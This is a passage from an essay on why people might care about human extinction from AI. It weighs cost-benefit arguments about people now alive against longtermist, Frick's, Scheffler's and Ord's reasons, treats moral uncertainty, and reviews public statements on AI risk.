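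The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be 30 per cent to deserve top priority. In China, the medians were 15 and 40 per cent. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked people how likely the death of a city of a million would have to be to deserve top priority. This lowered the median probability they required for human extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but didn't change how they ranked it against other issues. In another, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. Their priorities stayed the same, and their median estimate of the risk was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among people without the training.

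A utilitarian can reply that people may be wrong about what matters, and that fifteen minutes is little time to change their minds. But anyone who wants public support for AI safety has a practical reason to look for other arguments.

### A one per cent chance of being killed

A person who cares only about people now alive would lose a great deal in a catastrophe. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley put a price on this loss in a chapter written for *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley calculate as follows:

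1. Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is about 1.85 per cent a decade.
2. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe of this size would kill at least five in nine. Each American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
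3. A set of precautions costing less than $400 billion over the decade would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. The US Department of Transportation uses values between about $7 million and $16.5 million for saving one life. At $7 million, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 per cent a year for ten years, as if it all arrived at the end, reduces it to $646 billion.

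The precautions are therefore worth their cost even if only the benefit to Americans is counted. About $517 billion of that benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With less cautious assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent), the benefit exceeds $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

The 0.1-point reduction in risk in the third step is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds that differ in the ways we are uncertain about, and claiming that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They could be somewhat too optimistic and still be right about the policy, since a reduction of 0.062 points would be enough to justify its $400 billion cost. At most about $10 billion of that would go to AI safety and governance, and this part would pay for itself if it prevented a catastrophe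 in one world out of about 65,000.

Their estimate of the danger from AI is less secure. Ord's 10 per cent refers to existential catastrophes, which include a takeover that leaves people alive but permanently powerless. Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as a risk of mass death. This could exaggerate each American's chance of dying, but it matters less to the cost calculation, which depends on how much the precautions reduce the risk of death.

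The calculation supports research and regulation more clearly than it supports a long pause. A pause could deprive present people of new medicines, and by Bostrom's 2026 estimate of life expectancy, that loss could be enormous. An official who expected superintelligence to defeat ageing might therefore recommend gambling on its development out of the same concern for living people. The risk to existing people's lives is a better reason for delay if one doesn't share the largest transhumanist hopes.

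Shulman and Thornley think governments should rely on this argument because the usual longtermist one "overshoots". If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, a government could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents spend their lives training to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not put up with this for long. Longtermists can avoid the conclusion by limiting what a government may demand of its citizens, but then officials would use that limit, rather than the size of the future, to decide when to stop spending.

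They also claim that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy, since the best precautions come first and later ones achieve less. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first probability, and monitoring sewage for new germs would halve the second. The first measure adopted, whichever it is, removes half a percentage point, and the second removes only a quarter of a point.

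Refuges are the main exception, because they would save few of the people now alive but might allow survivors to rebuild. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund them to the extent that citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually. They are encouraged by the large effect of the utopian description in Schubert's experiment. A later attempt to change people's priorities by teaching them expected value failed, which is less encouraging, though $5 a year is a small contribution.

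### Humanity for its own sake

An extinction that killed nobody, for instance through universal infertility, would count as no loss in this calculation. Yet nearly half of the British participants in the sterilisation version of Schubert's study found extinction uniquely bad. Two philosophers have tried to explain what would be wrong with such an extinction without claiming that we should create as many happy people as possible.

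Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake. People who value a language or a species usually want it to survive, and not just for the happiness of its speakers or members. They also don't think that doubling the number of speakers makes the language twice as valuable. On Frick's account, we similarly have a reason to make sure there are future people, but not to fill the galaxy with them. He can therefore agree with Narveson that nobody has to have a child for the child's sake, and still think it would be terrible if everyone stopped having children.

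This avoids the astronomical numbers, but it may not require very much. Ten thousand people on a well-run island would keep humanity going, as a small population in a reserve keeps a species going. Shiller's proposal, in which AI replaces nearly everyone but a few human communities remain, might satisfy Frick's concern for survival. An objector would have to argue that humanity's value depends on its cultures and institutions as well as its survival, and that ten thousand people could not sustain enough of them.

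In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler starts from what we need from future people instead of what we owe them. By the "afterlife" he means other people's lives after our own deaths. He asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He also considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. He conjectures that in either case many of our activities would seem much less worth doing. A cancer researcher may expect to die before anyone finds a cure, and her work makes sense to her because others will continue it. Scheffler thinks the effect might extend to art, scholarship and other activities with less obviously distant goals.

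If he is right, even a rather selfish person has a reason to care whether humanity outlives her. But his claim is about psychology, and people probably differ. A man who mainly enjoys cooking and playing chess might still be happy knowing that the asteroid was coming.

Most people who know that humanity will inevitably die out still go to work. We seem to need a future long enough for our projects, which may be a few decades for a cancer researcher and a few centuries for a composer. Scheffler's argument therefore gives us a strong reason to prevent AI from killing everyone this century, but hardly any reason to care whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion.

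### Ancestors and recklessness

Ord offers several arguments in *The Precipice* besides the size of the future, including one about the past. He draws on Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Earlier generations built up farming, medicine, science and law, and much of their work was for people they would never meet. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* describes an existential catastrophe as a betrayal of those generations' trust that later ones would make this work worthwhile.

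Our ancestors are dead, so if we owe them for what they left us, we can meet that debt only by benefiting later generations. It is hard to say how much we owe. Our ancestors wanted many things that we feel free to ignore, such as the triumph of their religion or the survival of their dynasty, and it isn't clear why their hope for descendants should bind us when those wishes don't. Still, a person who is grateful for what she inherited has a reason not to let it all be destroyed, and that reason doesn't get stronger if her descendants might settle more planets.

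Ord also applies the language of character to civilisation as a whole, comparing humanity to an adolescent strong enough to get into serious trouble but lacking foresight and self-control. A country that raced to build a machine its own engineers feared might kill everyone would be reckless, even if no disaster followed. Recklessness is a vice only when something important is at risk, so this criticism depends on some further value. But it needs little more than the view that the lives of one's neighbours are important, which almost everyone already holds.

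His last argument is that if there is no other intelligent life in the universe, human extinction may leave nobody who can understand it. This makes survival more important, but it is an odd reason to fear a superintelligence, since a machine that killed us would presumably understand the universe well. To object to such a successor, one has to care about consciousness or human values as well as intelligence.

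Cremer and Kemp accept that virtues and duties between generations can explain why people should worry about extinction. They deny that such reasons support strong longtermism, and the arguments above confirm this. The table compares those arguments with the combined view. "Stagnation" means the peaceful billion years without major new technology.

| Ground for concern | Is extinction bad? | Is stagnation a catastrophe? | How much should we sacrifice now? | Is replacement by AI acceptable? |
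|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism with transhumanist hopes | Yes, far worse than almost anything else | Yes | Almost any amount | Yes, if the successors are happier |
| Deaths of people now alive | Yes, if it kills them | No, unless it costs them cures they would have had | About what they would pay for their own safety | Not by force, but a gradual and voluntary one harms few |
| Value of humanity itself (Frick) | Yes, even if nobody dies early | No | A good deal, but with no exact measure | No, unless some humans remain or the successors count as humanity |
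| Our projects (Scheffler) | Yes, if it comes soon | No, for most projects | Enough to protect the next few centuries | Perhaps, if the successors carry our projects on |
| Debts to the past (Ord) | Yes | No, if we look after what we inherited | As much as gratitude requires | Perhaps, if the successors are worthy heirs |
| Civilisational virtue (Ord) | Yes, if we cause it by carelessness | No | What a prudent society would spend | Not if we rush into it |
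| Cosmic significance (Ord) | Yes, if no other intelligence remains | Probably not | Unclear | Yes, if intelligence is all that matters |

Some of these entries are debatable, because Frick, Scheffler and Ord did not all discuss AI successors or a technological plateau in these terms. But people can oppose a hostile AI that kills everyone without accepting either idea. The ideas make the most difference to stagnation and to the size of the sacrifice. Several of the other grounds also give reasons against replacing humans with happier machines, while total utilitarianism does not.

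The grounds can also support each other. A scientist might want to protect her children, hope that others will continue her research, and think it shameful to waste what earlier generations left her. She can't add these reasons up as neatly as Bostrom added up lives, but she can still know that a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying is too high.

### A small chance that the total view is right

Many people find some truth in several of these views and are unsure how much weight to give each. One way to handle moral uncertainty is to treat it like any other uncertainty. We estimate the probability that each theory is correct, multiply it by how good an act would be according to that theory, add the results, and choose the act with the highest total.

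Suppose a project would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, and the same money could instead save a million people from malaria. If humanity's future contains 10<sup>16</sup> lives, the project is worth ten billion lives on the total view. Someone who gives the total view only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and multiplies by that probability, still values the project at 100 million lives, a hundred times what the malaria programme would save. She would choose the malaria programme only if she put the probability below one in 10,000. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed in 2017 that, when the populations are large enough, people who use this method should generally choose as the total view or a close relative of it recommends, even if they think that view is probably false.

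Critics object that this isn't much of a compromise. A person who was 99 per cent sure that we have no duty to create happy people would spend her life acting as if we had one. The method also gives influence to any theory that assigns large enough values to outcomes, including theories that oppose settling space. The settled galaxy described earlier is worth 90 units if happiness and suffering count equally, and −100 if suffering counts twenty times as much. Someone who thought these two views equally likely, and gave no weight to any other, would expect the galaxy to be worth −5 units, so she would expect settling it to do more harm than good.

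The theories may also not share a scale. The calculation treats one unit of value on the total view as equal to one unit on a person-affecting view, and it is hard to see what could make that true. We could instead give every theory the same range, scoring its best available option 1 and its worst 0. If the total view has a 10 per cent chance of being right and recommends the extinction project, while a person-affecting view has a 90 per cent chance and recommends malaria work, the extinction project scores 0.1 and malaria work scores 0.9. The 10<sup>16</sup> lives no longer affect the result. This seems too extreme in the other direction, since a theory on which the choice hardly matters gets the same range as one on which everything depends on it.

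The moral parliament that Bostrom suggested falls somewhere between. If total utilitarians held ten seats out of a hundred, they could not impose a wartime budget on everyone else. But they could trade their votes on matters they cared less about, such as parks or pensions, for more spending on pandemics and AI safety. The other members would have little reason to refuse, because most of them also want to survive. The result might closely resemble Shulman and Thornley's policy, with some money for refuges.

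Cremer and Kemp also start from moral uncertainty, but they conclude that researchers should separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of what would be good or bad about extinction. An engineer who fears for her children and a philosopher who values the future settlement of other galaxies could then work on the same problem. Somebody, preferably the public, would still have to decide how much money to divert from hospitals to that work.

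### What public appeals now say

The best-known public warnings about AI rely very little on the two ideas. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't mention posthumans or how many people might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley also group AI with pandemics and nuclear war, two dangers that people fear mainly because they themselves could be killed.

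Yudkowsky and Soares express the same fear in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their proposal to make some researchers more intelligent shows that they still hold some transhumanist hopes. But a reader who finds that proposal repellent can still accept their main argument, because the deaths it warns of would include her own and her family's.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, appealed to a wider range of values in its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its list of concerns ends with extinction, after national security risks and the loss of people's economic role, freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control. The signatories ranged from the nationalist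 broadcaster Steve Bannon to Prince Harry, who probably don't both accept total utilitarianism.

These documents show what their organisers thought would persuade people, which may differ from their own reasons. Someone who agreed with Soares that never building artificial general intelligence would be an astronomical tragedy would have an obvious reason to leave that out of a public appeal. Gleiberman would presumably see this as more evidence of a Trojan horse. But the signatories endorsed the published words, and the October statement would give the public a say that the total view does not require. A total utilitarian convinced that superintelligence was safe would want to build it whether or not most people agreed, unless ignoring them was likely to make things worse.
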